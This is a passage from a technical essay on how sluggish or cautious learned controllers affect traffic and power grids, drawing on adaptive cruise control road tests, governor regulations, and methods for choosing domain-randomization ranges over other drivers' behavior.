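How much a swing grows also depends on how many cars respond weakly. At the worst frequency, a car with the original gains shrinks a swing by about 4%, so two of them can cancel the effect of one car with halved gains. A single sluggish car among responsive ones is therefore unlikely to cause a traffic jam. A jam is more likely if a manufacturer puts the same sluggish controller into a large share of the cars on a road.

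The calculation leaves out the lag of engines and brakes, and it assumes small swings and identical cars except where it mixes the two kinds. Delay usually makes amplification worse and limits how far a designer can raise the gain. String stability also requires a minimum gain, which a longer headway lowers. The review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives the condition for a simpler model in which a car adjusts its speed only to the spacing. In that model, the headway has to be at least twice the time scale on which the car changes its speed.

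### Commercial cruise control on the road

Tests of adaptive cruise control show how sluggish control affects traffic, but not that randomization makes controllers sluggish, because engineers designed and tuned the controllers tested by hand.

Early simulations gave optimistic results. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, equipping 20% of vehicles with suitable cruise controls almost eliminated congestion. Such results depended on how the researchers assumed the controllers would behave.

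Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted the rule above, with a sensing delay added, to data from each car following a leader that changed speed. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest distance setting. Ignoring the delay, the fitted gains give totals of 0.3 to 0.9 in the condition above, far below the required 2. One of the more responsive cars had a speed gain of 0.34 and a headway of 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting. With its fitted gains, it would have needed a headway of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition.

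The researchers then had seven cars of that model follow a leader in a single lane, all at the shortest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each follower braked harder than the car ahead. The 6 mph drop in speed grew to a 25 mph drop by the last car, whose cruise control then switched off because it did not work below 25 mph. The drop grew by an average of about 23% per car, three times the rate in the halved-gain example. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown, so it may understate how unstable the real cars are.

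Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, tested ten cars from seven brands at lower speeds, between 30 and 60 km/h. The cars typically took 1 to 1.5 seconds to respond to a change ahead. When a programmed lead car braked and sped up again, the disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last at the shortest distance setting, stayed about the same at the medium setting, and shrank by almost half at the longest. The pattern held when the researchers changed the order of the cars.

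On a second track, with hills and curves, a disturbance formed even though the leader held a nearly constant 30 km/h. It began when the cars behind the leader slowed a little where a downhill stretch turned uphill. With the shortest setting, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Even with the longest setting, the disturbance grew over the first few cars before it shrank. In several of the experiments, drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene.

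The two teams disagree about whether the longest setting is stable, probably in part because the longest settings in the low-speed tests were very long. Some gaps exceeded 4 seconds at 30 km/h, whereas Gunter and colleagues fitted headways of 1.7 to 2.1 seconds plus a fixed distance. Gunter and colleagues also judged stability from fitted models, while Ciuffo and colleagues compared the measured speeds of the cars in the line.

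Neither experiment varied how strongly the same car responds, but a smaller test did. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, replaced the cruise-control software of a Honda Civic with a modified version of Openpilot, an open-source driving system. In such systems, a planner chooses a target speed and acceleration, and a low-level controller turns them into gas and brake commands. The researchers changed only the low-level controller. The slow version had half the gain on speed errors and sent a command 40% smaller for the same desired acceleration.

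Behind a human-driven car, the fast version damped the leader's speed changes and the slow version amplified them. Because both versions used the same planning rule, this is the most direct evidence here that a weak response itself causes amplification. However, the published comparison includes only one drive with each version, and the leader drove naturally, so the two versions did not face identical disturbances.

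In simulations from the same work, the researchers doubled the gain that converts planned acceleration directly into a command. The car damped disturbances better, but its speed oscillated during steady driving, so they recommend raising such gains gradually.

More recent road tests suggest that the problem persists. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 km through Germany in late 2023. One car never settled to a constant speed, even behind a leader driving at a steady speed. Its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 m/s either way every 27 seconds, a frequency close to the one that grew fastest in the halved-gain example. Another car following it did not damp the oscillation.

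This fault had little effect on the car that had it. Donà and colleagues estimate that removing the oscillation would cut that car's fuel use by only about 1%. But when they simulated 20-car lines behind a lead car with this fault, typical acceleration more than doubled and traffic flow fell by 1.5%. They think the simulation may overstate the effect, because real controllers probably ignore some small speed changes. Still, a manufacturer that tested only the comfort and fuel use of its own car would have little reason to fix it.

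Korbmacher and colleagues attribute slow responses to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving. The same preference could affect a trained controller, because many reward functions penalize abrupt acceleration. This penalty could produce a controller that looks smooth on its own but amplifies slow disturbances in a line of vehicles.

Giving the controller earlier information can speed up its response without simply raising the gain. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which four cars were string unstable with ordinary cruise control but stable when they exchanged data by radio. In another experiment, radio links reduced the headway from 1.1–2.2 seconds to 0.6 seconds.

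### Are these controllers worse than people?

Human drivers also create traffic waves, so an unstable cruise control isn't necessarily worse than the driver it replaces. In a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any bottleneck or outside disturbance. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) found instability in an electric luxury sedan but warns against concluding that the system is worse than a human driver.

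Human drivers did much better in a newer experiment. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, studied a line of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China. In a run at about 39 km/h, small disturbances faded instead of growing into waves. The team also simulated a similar line using the commercial controller that Gunter and colleagues had fitted, and six bands of stop-and-go traffic appeared. Fuel use in the simulations was 2.7 to 5 times as high as in matched simulations where disturbances were not amplified.

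Zhou and Jin's team suggest that people damp disturbances because they leave disproportionately more room above a certain speed, which lets them absorb a slowdown gradually. This fits the idea that extra space can replace a quick response. But the automated line was only simulated, and a real line of 25 commercial cars might behave differently, so the experiment is better evidence that people can damp disturbances than of how much worse the controllers are.

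### When other drivers take the gap

On roads with several lanes, a longer headway also leaves space that other drivers can move into. The controlled car then has to slow down to reopen its gap, and the cars behind it have to slow down too. The controller loses road space to less cautious drivers, much as cautious network senders lost bandwidth to Cubic.

In a 2019 test that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, seven cars with cruise control and lane centering traveled almost 500 km in a line on public roads. Aggressive lane changes by other drivers made it hard to keep the line together. Lines of more than three or four cars also became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds oscillated.

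In the Waymo recordings from the first section, Alhuraish and colleagues found that the Waymo car slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a driver cut in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. A cut-in in front of the Waymo car therefore typically sent a somewhat larger slowdown to the traffic behind. The Waymo car's caution may not explain the whole difference, because drivers tended to cut in front of it at higher speeds.

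The recordings don't show that long gaps attract more cut-ins. The researchers counted 706 in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars, but the totals aren't comparable because each scene contained one Waymo car and often many others. The researchers suggest that the Waymo car's larger following gap gives other drivers fewer opportunities to cut in, but this seems inconsistent with the extra room a larger gap provides. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary one car's following gap in similar traffic and count cut-ins per kilometer.

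Cut-ins also limit how cautious a car can be. If other drivers fill every gap it opens, the car keeps dropping back and never reaches the headway that would make it stable. In the extreme case it stops, as some robotaxis have, and becomes an obstacle.

### Power plants that hold back

Cautious controllers can weaken an electricity grid in a different way. Cars in a line pass a disturbance from one to the next, but power plants on a grid all respond to roughly the same signal, the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 Hz in North America. If a large plant fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency drops across the grid.

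Automatic controls called governors then raise the output of other plants. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) describes this primary frequency response as critical to reliable operation. It begins within seconds, without instructions from a grid operator, and has to keep the frequency from falling to the level at which the grid automatically disconnects customers.

A governor's deadband and droop determine how cautious it is. The deadband is the range of small frequency changes that the governor ignores. Outside that range, as NERC's *2019 Generator Owner Survey Summary Report* (2020) explains, the governor responds in proportion to the deviation, according to its droop. Droop is the percentage change in frequency that would move a plant through its full range of output, so a larger droop means a lower gain. With a droop of 5%, the governor would raise output by the plant's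 full range if frequency fell by 3 Hz, and by 2% of that range if it fell by 0.06 Hz.

Suppose plants with a total capacity of 100,000 megawatts all have this droop and the grid loses 2,000 megawatts. If we ignore deadbands and changes in demand, each plant raises its output by 2% of its capacity, and the frequency settles 0.06 Hz lower. If two thirds of the plants don't respond, the others have to raise their output by 6% of their capacity, and the frequency settles 0.18 Hz lower. The grid is weaker because too few plants correct the error, even though no controller has amplified it.

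A power plant's owner has little incentive to have it respond to changes in grid frequency, since one plant's response barely affects the frequency and steady output suits the owner. E&E News reported FERC's concern that some coal and gas plants were limiting their response for economic reasons. According to FERC, "a significant portion" of generator operators east of the Rocky Mountains had governor settings that inhibited or prevented primary frequency response.

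Studies had already documented a decline in the overall response. NERC (2012), the organization that sets reliability standards for North American grids, traced the decline and projected how it might continue. NETL, a US Energy Department laboratory, charted five years of decline on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. NERC did not consider the problem a major threat to reliability when FERC began its inquiry, so this example shows a shrinking safety margin, not blackouts caused by cautious governors.

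According to National Law Review, regulators were concerned about the grid's reliance on conventional generators as well as about plant settings. Those generators had historically provided most of the response, so a growing share of wind and solar power could weaken it even if no operator changed a setting.

FERC's *Order No. 842* (2018) requires new generating facilities, large and small, to install, maintain and operate equipment that can provide primary frequency response. It also sets a maximum deadband and a maximum droop. Since a larger droop means a weaker response, the maximum droop is in effect a minimum gain. The order therefore limits how weakly operators can set their plants to respond, whereas regulators usually worry about controllers that act too strongly.

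People chose these settings by hand, as they did with cruise control. But the designer of a trained controller may also measure performance one unit at a time, and a controller that leaves most of the work to its counterparts can look both safe and efficient in that test.

### When gentle driving calms traffic

Gentle control has also smoothed traffic, unlike in the cruise-control tests. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with one controlled car among about 20 human-driven ones on a circular track. Stop-and-go waves formed while people drove all the cars. Traffic became noticeably smoother when the controlled car switched to automated driving with a long gap. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) adds that the wave returned once a person took over that car again, which is good evidence that the controller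 had suppressed it.

A later test took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, as part of an experiment with 100 automated vehicles. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single car driving differently in one of four lanes reduced speed oscillations and made speeds more even among the vehicles around it. Roadside cameras tracked all the traffic, so the team could measure the effect on other drivers as well as its own car.

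A simplified example, not the rule either team used, shows why a gentle response helps here but did harm in the cruise-control tests. Suppose a car reacts only to the difference between its speed and that of the car ahead, with a gain of 0.1, and doesn't try to hold a particular headway. If the speed of the car ahead varies by 3 m/s either way over a 30-second cycle, this car's speed varies by only 1.3 m/s either way, while the gap between them grows and shrinks by about 13 m.

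The halved-gain car in the table would turn the same swing into one of 3.2 m/s, even though its speed gain is three times as high. It targets a fixed headway but responds too late, so it has to overcorrect. The gentler car lets the gap absorb the disturbance, so it doesn't need to overcorrect.

This works only if the car has enough room. With a gain this low, a lasting slowdown can use up the whole gap, as in the first section, so the car also needs a firm braking rule for when space runs short. On a highway, other drivers can also move into the gap, which they can't do on a circular track with one lane.

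A controller that becomes gentle after training on a wide range of counterparts could therefore calm traffic or disturb it. Its weak responses are likely to amplify slow disturbances if its reward pushes it to hold a short, fixed headway, but may smooth them out if it can safely let the gap vary. Engineers can test which has happened by varying a simulated leader's speed in cycles of 20 to 60 seconds and comparing the follower's speed swings with the leader's. The test should include swings of several sizes, because a neural network may respond differently to small and large changes.

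*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains controllers to smooth highway traffic and reduce energy use when only a small percentage of vehicles are automated. The training simulator replays recorded highway trajectories, so the controllers learn from real speed changes instead of an invented range. The basic simulator has only one lane, so the researchers added a lane-changing model, fitted to data, that lets other drivers move into gaps. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, a cruise controller trained by reinforcement learning improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves in the 100-vehicle experiment on Interstate 24.

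## How should ranges over other systems' behavior be set?

A sensible default is to fit the range to how other systems behave, leave out behavior that could never occur, and check the range again once the new controller is in use. Experiments support parts of this approach, but most used physical parameters, simulated pedestrians or cooperative games. None compares all the rules below on one task, so choosing a rule still takes engineering judgment.

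### Fitting the range to recorded behavior

Suppose engineers have recordings of 1,000 drivers reacting to a merging car, and estimate how strongly each one speeds up. They could set the range to include the middle 95% of these estimates. That percentage is the coverage level, the share of counterparts inside the range. If the estimates follow a bell curve, raising coverage from 90% to 99.9% doubles the range's width. With 1,000 recordings, only one driver falls outside the 99.9% range, so its limits depend on a few unusual people or bad measurements.

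Lee recommends identifying a robot's important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing only over the remaining uncertainty. In traffic, the range also has to cover the differences between drivers, which don't shrink as engineers collect more data.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a formal version of this rule. It fits the sampling distribution $p_\phi$ to recorded steps, each consisting of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s_i'$:

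$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\right]$$

Here $P_\xi$ is the probability of the next state in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, so the fit favors distributions that make the recorded steps likely. Fickinger and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the distribution shrinks to a single point at the true parameters. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system and that the data are sufficient to distinguish the system's parameters from any other combination.

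The theory also assumes one real system with fixed dynamics, which suits a robot but not a population of drivers. Because the formula scores each step separately, it can't distinguish a mix of calm and aggressive drivers from drivers who change temperament at every step. A designer who wants to distinguish them would have to score whole encounters, drawing $\xi$ once per encounter.

In practice, a fitted range can also collapse when it shouldn't. In *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of fitting physical parameters on simulated robots. One method, DROID, consistently shrank its distribution almost to a point, leaving the controller hardly any variation to train on. DROPO, which also worked from fixed recordings, had the highest average performance. So designers should check the width of a fitted range before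 training on it.

Danesh and colleagues use recordings from the real system to decide when to stop widening the randomization range. Their method trains several networks to predict future reward, pushing their predictions to agree in familiar conditions and differ in newly randomized ones. If the predictions differ on the recordings, the method widens the range and retrains until the disagreement falls below a threshold. If that never happens, either the randomization or the recordings are unsuitable. Unlike widening based on performance alone, this rule ties the stopping point to real data. The experiments covered physical parameters, though, and recordings of other systems would still show only their past reactions.

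### When the recordings go out of date

Drivers may treat the new controller differently than they treated the cars in the recordings, as they seem to with Waymo's cars. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem can be in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian.

The car predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight ahead and stays outside a certain radius of the predicted path. The researchers set the radius with a technique called conformal prediction. They run the simulation 1,000 times and measure how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction each time. For 90% coverage, their formula sets the radius to the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th, to allow for an unrepresentative sample.

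The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so the pedestrian's path depends on how the car drives. When the researchers calibrated the radius only once, it came out at about 0.54 in the simulator's units, compared with about 0.78 for a method that kept recalibrating. With the radius about 30% smaller, coverage fell to nearly zero, probably because the car pushed every pedestrian off the predicted path by a similar amount. The 90% guarantee no longer held, although pedestrians who left the predicted area were not necessarily hit, since they were getting out of the way.

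The remedy is to start with a very wide radius and shrink it in rounds. After each round, the researchers measure the error level $q$ under the current controller. If it is no larger than the current radius $r$, the next radius is

$$r_{\text{next}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper estimate of how much the others' paths change when the radius changes. More reactive counterparts have a larger $\kappa$, so the radius shrinks more slowly.

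In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. It started with a radius of 8 m, and the first measured error level was 1.31 m. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the next radius was $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ m. After five rounds, the radius was 1.02 m. The quadcopter's score for progress toward its goal eventually rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The final radius was smaller than the first measured error, so the other quadcopters evidently became easier to predict once this one gave them less room.

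This example is a less demanding test than it looks, because the other quadcopters had also been trained to avoid collisions, so every calibration rule avoided them. The proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ below 1/3. The researchers used 0.6, so they observed convergence but had no guarantee of it.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) also recalibrates in rounds and gives a condition for when the process settles. Suppose adding 1 m to the safety margin changes other drivers' behavior enough to require another 0.5 m, which then requires another 0.25 m, and so on. The margin grows by 2 m in total and stops. If each meter required another 1.2 m, the margin would keep growing. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

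Its safety guarantee applies only once the process has settled. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes a different weakness in AdaptNC, which adjusts its thresholds continuously but guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. Such a method could miss often just after a controller update and still meet its guarantee by missing less often later.

These methods set a safety margin for a planner. Applying them to a training range would mean retraining the controller in every round, which none of these experiments tests. The closest evidence comes from SimOpt, a method in the benchmark by Tiboni and colleagues that refits physical parameters using data from each newly trained policy. It solved most tasks within five rounds, with about 10 seconds of data in total, but a bad policy in an intermediate round could spoil the later ones. Tiboni and colleagues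 point out that a robot arm that moves only through air gathers no useful data about the objects it should handle. Starting with a very wide range has a similar drawback, because a car that becomes too timid to merge would learn nothing about how drivers react to merging.

### Leaving out hopeless counterparts

Lanier and colleagues designed their method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning, for ranges that include impossible conditions, such as the bowl in the locked cabinet. A condition $\theta$ is feasible if some controller could earn at least a chosen score $\lambda$ in it:

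$$\mathcal{F}^{\lambda} = \{\theta : \max_\pi U(\pi, \theta) \ge \lambda\}$$

where $U(\pi, \theta)$ is the average score of controller $\pi$ in condition $\theta$. During training, an adversary chooses conditions in which the main controller does badly. For each candidate condition, the method also trains a specialist on that condition alone. If even the specialist scores below $\lambda$, the adversary pays a large penalty, so it favors conditions that are hard but solvable.

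Training on impossible conditions can make a controller reckless as well as too cautious. In one test, a robot on a small platform surrounded by lava had to find a hidden goal, which could be on the platform or in the lava. The robot lost 1 point per step and 15 points for stepping into the lava, which also ended the episode. Worst-case training taught it to jump straight into the lava, because the adversary always put the goal there and searching the platform only lost more points. Uniform randomization had the same result, since most of the possible goals were in the lava. The new method excluded goals in the lava and had the best worst-case score on the remaining goals.

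The method also did best across three simulated robots pushed by random forces, although ordinary domain randomization and regret-based training sometimes worked well. None of these tests varied another system's behavior.

The rule could be dangerous with real drivers. In the invented merging example, the best payoff with a driver who blocks is 0, for waiting. If $\lambda$ is 1, training leaves out every blocker, so the controller learns to go every time and crashes when it meets one. The rule can safely exclude counterparts that can't exist, but a driver who makes merging impossible may still be on the road. The designer should keep such drivers in training at a realistic frequency and reward the controller for backing off safely.

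Another limitation is that the specialist trains against a counterpart whose rule for reacting is fixed. A driver who seems manageable in the simulator may become harder to deal with after learning that the car always gives way. Training a specialist for every candidate also takes a lot of computation. If a specialist's training fails, the method will discard a counterpart that a better controller could have handled.

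### Training for low regret

Regret-based training concentrates on counterparts with whom the controller could do much better than it does now. It has produced good results when the counterparts were whole learned agents. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates by repeating two steps. It creates a teammate that does well with its own best partner but badly with the current agent, then trains the agent with all the teammates created so far.

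Rewarding teammates for high regret also rewards sabotage, since a teammate can cooperate with its best partner and ruin the game with anyone else. An agent can learn little from such a teammate, because nothing it does will help once the game is ruined. ROTATE therefore also rewards teammates for remaining able to succeed with some partner from any situation that comes up in training.

In a small test game, two agents earned a point each time they made the same choice, but either could end the game at a loss. Teammates trained only for high regret were almost certain to end the game in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never ended it.

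Wang and colleagues then tested ROTATE on five cooking games and a foraging game, with 9 to 13 teammates per game that the agent had not encountered in training. It did better than the other methods in every game except a kitchen where each player could cook alone. Worst-case training, which uses the teammates with the worst results, did best there, but it did worst in the foraging game and in a kitchen where neither player could succeed alone. Worst-case training may therefore work better for a controller that can succeed alone than for one that needs others to make room, as a merging car does.

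The best level of cooperation also depended on the game. In one kitchen, the agent learned most from moderately cooperative teammates, while in the foraging game more capable teammates worked better. There may be no single level of difficulty that suits every task.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) reports less favorable results for regret. Training for the best worst-case score gave the highest average performance, and training for the lowest worst-case regret came second. Both considerably outperformed the alternatives. In one kitchen, uniform sampling left at least one scenario with a score near zero. One suggested reason regret came second is that the estimates it needs of the best possible score with each partner may have been too rough.

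The evidence for choosing difficult partners instead of sampling uniformly is stronger than the evidence for using regret instead of worst-case scores. All of this evidence comes from games in which both players share a reward, whereas drivers have their own goals. ROTATE's teammates also respond only to the current situation, so they can't learn that the controller is easy to exploit.

### Limiting how many traits are extreme at once

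In 2004 Bertsimas and Sim proposed a way to make robust optimization less cautious. The designer sets a budget, which is the maximum number of uncertain quantities assumed to take their worst values at the same time.

Suppose a merging car needs a gap of 10 m with an ordinary driver. It needs 6 m more if the driver reacts slowly, 7 m more if the driver's brakes are weak, 10 m more if the driver refuses to slow down, and 12 m more if the driver accelerates hard. Each of these four conditions applies to 10% of drivers. As in the earlier example, gaps pass every 2 seconds and average 30 m. These numbers are invented.

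| Extreme traits allowed at once | Gap the car waits for | Average wait | Drivers not covered, if traits are independent | Drivers not covered, if the same 10% are extreme in everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 3 s | 34% | 10% |
| 1 | 22 m | 4 s | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 32 m | 6 s | 0.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 39 m | 7 s | 0.01% | 10% |
| 4 | 45 m | 9 s | 0% | 0% |

The budget is useful only if the designer knows how the traits are correlated. If they are independent, a budget of two covers 99.6% of drivers and cuts the wait by about a third compared with preparing for every trait to be extreme at once. If the same drivers are extreme in every trait, that budget covers only 90% of drivers.

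The controller's own behavior can also push other systems to several extremes at once. A driver who loses patience with a hesitant car may accelerate hard and refuse to give way, even if drivers rarely do both together in ordinary traffic.

In a simulator, the designer could draw at most two traits from the extreme parts of their ranges and the rest from the normal parts. Using such a budget of extreme traits in training is a matter of engineering judgment. The closest experiment, by Bai, Lu and colleagues, limited which groups of parameters varied rather than how many could be extreme at once.

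### Drawing whole drivers

A simulator can draw all of a driver's traits together rather than one at a time. Separate draws can produce drivers who couldn't exist, and a controller trained among them prepares for traffic it will never meet. Suppose the simulator draws a driver's gain (per second) and reaction delay (in seconds) separately, each uniformly between 0.2 and 2. In the simple delay model from the previous section, a driver overcorrects more and more whenever the gain times the delay exceeds about 1.57. About 30% of the simulated drivers exceed that limit, so they couldn't hold a steady gap behind any car.

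To avoid this, engineers can fit a reactive model to each recorded driver and sample all of that driver's parameters together, adding small random changes to allow for errors in the fit. Lee likewise recommends using plausible dependencies between parameters when randomizing a robot's physics, but offers this as advice, not as an experimental result.

ROTATE takes this idea further by using complete learned policies as teammates, with no separate parameters to combine. Its results show that whole behaviors can make good training partners, but not that realistic correlations were the reason, since Wang and colleagues did not compare these teammates with ones built from independent traits. The drone races described earlier also didn't isolate the effect of varying related parameters together.

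A fitted driver is reliable only in situations like those in the recordings. If people rarely leave gaps as long as the new controller does, the recordings contain little evidence of how other drivers respond to one. Drawing whole drivers therefore removes impossible combinations, but the drivers drawn may still react unrealistically to the new controller.

### Identifying the counterpart while acting

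A controller that can quickly identify which counterpart it faces loses less performance when trained on a wide range. *PrivilegedDreamer* adds a recurrent network that estimates hidden parameters from recent observations and passes the estimate to the controller. During training, the simulator supplies the true values, so the network can learn from its errors.

Its developers tested it on five simulated tasks with hidden physical parameters, including a pendulum whose mass varied from 0.1 to 2 times normal. It averaged 669, compared with 473 for the same learning system without the additions. The estimates came within 5% of the true values after a few steps. Simplified versions needed more than 500 steps on one task and sometimes settled on the wrong value.

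In traffic, a controller needs to identify how other drivers behave quickly, because a merge may last only 5 seconds. At ten decisions per second, a few steps take less than a second, but 500 steps take 50 seconds. A controller that needed 500 steps would spend the whole merge acting on its compromise for unknown drivers.

PrivilegedDreamer scored lower than a standard algorithm (789 against 946) on one task, throwing a ball of unknown mass. Its developers suspect that it had too little time to estimate the mass before the throw, and that errors then built up in the predicted flight. Some encounters with other drivers are similar, because the car has to commit before it has observed much of their behavior.

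When another system's behavior changes, averaging more observations makes the estimate of that behavior steadier but slower to update. Suppose each observation of a driver's aggressiveness has a typical error of 0.5, and there are ten observations per second. Averaging 25 observations reduces the error to 0.1, but the average takes 2.5 seconds to catch up fully after the driver's behavior changes. Averaging four observations takes only 0.4 seconds, but the error is 0.25.

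Acting on an outdated estimate can be worse than acting without one. In the earlier gain example, a controller that estimates the neighbor's amplification of corrections as $\hat g$ uses a gain of $1/\hat g$. The error grows if the true amplification is more than twice the estimate. A controller should therefore stay close to its compromise gain until its estimate is fairly certain, and return to that gain when the neighbor behaves unexpectedly.

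Designers can prepare a controller for drivers whose behavior changes by letting simulated drivers change partway through an episode. Astraea, a learned congestion controller, handled changing links badly after training only on links that stayed fixed during each episode. Applying this lesson to drivers is still a matter of engineering judgment. PrivilegedDreamer varied only physical parameters and leaves hidden parameters that affect other agents' behavior to future work.

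### Testing several widths

Whichever rule sets the range, the designer still has to choose its width. The most direct way is to train the controller at several widths and compare the results.

1. Set aside some recorded counterparts before fitting anything, and use them only for testing. Wang and colleagues tested on unseen teammates in this way, and Lee recommends testing both normal and held-out conditions.
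2. Train several controllers at each width with the same reward, network and training time, then train some of them for longer to separate caution from unfinished learning. Comparing widths has experimental support for physical parameters: Cha and colleagues found that the middle of three widths gave their humanoid robot the smallest speed error. Repeating the comparison with longer training is engineering judgment.
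3. Plot three results against width: performance with ordinary counterparts, performance with held-out ones, and the controller's gain or response time when the car ahead slows. Adding the third measurement is engineering judgment.
4. Run many copies of the controller side by side, both in a line and mixed with ordinary drivers. The road tests of cruise controls support this step, but its use for choosing a training range is untested.
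5. Choose the width at which further coverage stops being worth its cost. This depends on how the designer values delay, risk and the effect on others, so no experiment can settle it.
6. After deployment, compare how counterparts react with what the range predicted, and refit if necessary. The pedestrian and quadcopter simulations support recalibration for planners, but not yet for training ranges.

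The table shows what such a test might look like for a car that merges and then follows other traffic. The gains, merge times and incident counts are invented. An incident means that another driver has to brake hard.

| Recorded drivers covered | Gain on speed difference | Merge time, ordinary drivers | Incidents per 10,000 merges, held-out drivers | Extra delay per incident avoided | Worst speed swing after ten copies |
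|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one typical driver | 0.60 | 4.0 s | 300 | – | no growth |
| 80% | 0.57 | 4.2 s | 80 | 9 s | no growth |
| 95% | 0.54 | 4.6 s | 20 | 67 s | no growth |
| 99% | 0.39 | 6.0 s | 12 | 1,750 s | 26% larger |
| 99.9% | 0.30 | 9.0 s | 10 | 15,000 s | doubled |

The delay column compares each row with the one above. Going from 80% to 95% coverage adds 0.4 seconds to each merge. Over 10,000 merges, that adds 4,000 seconds and avoids 60 incidents, or 67 seconds of delay per incident avoided. Going from 95% to 99% adds 14,000 seconds and avoids only eight incidents, or about 29 minutes per incident avoided. A designer who would accept at most ten minutes of total delay to avoid one incident should stop at 95%.

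If the incidents were crashes, preventing each one might be well worth 1,750 seconds, and the designer would prefer 99%. The last column shows why 99% could still be a mistake. The column uses the string-stability formula from the previous section, with a headway of 1.5 seconds and a spacing gain that falls in proportion from 0.25. At 99%, each car makes the worst speed swings about 2% larger, so they grow by about a quarter over ten cars. Lengthening the headway to about 1.85 seconds would stop the growth but reduce the lane's capacity by about 17%. The designer could also try a controller with memory, which might keep a higher gain with ordinary drivers.

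Suppose the designer chooses a range that covers 95% of the recorded reactions and deploys the car. If drivers react as they did in the recordings, about 20 of the first 400 reactions should fall outside the range. If 48 do, that is far too many to be chance, and the designer should refit the range to the new data, retrain and count again. If the share outside the range keeps rising after each round, the car's growing caution may be changing how drivers treat it. In that case, widening the range further would make the problem worse.
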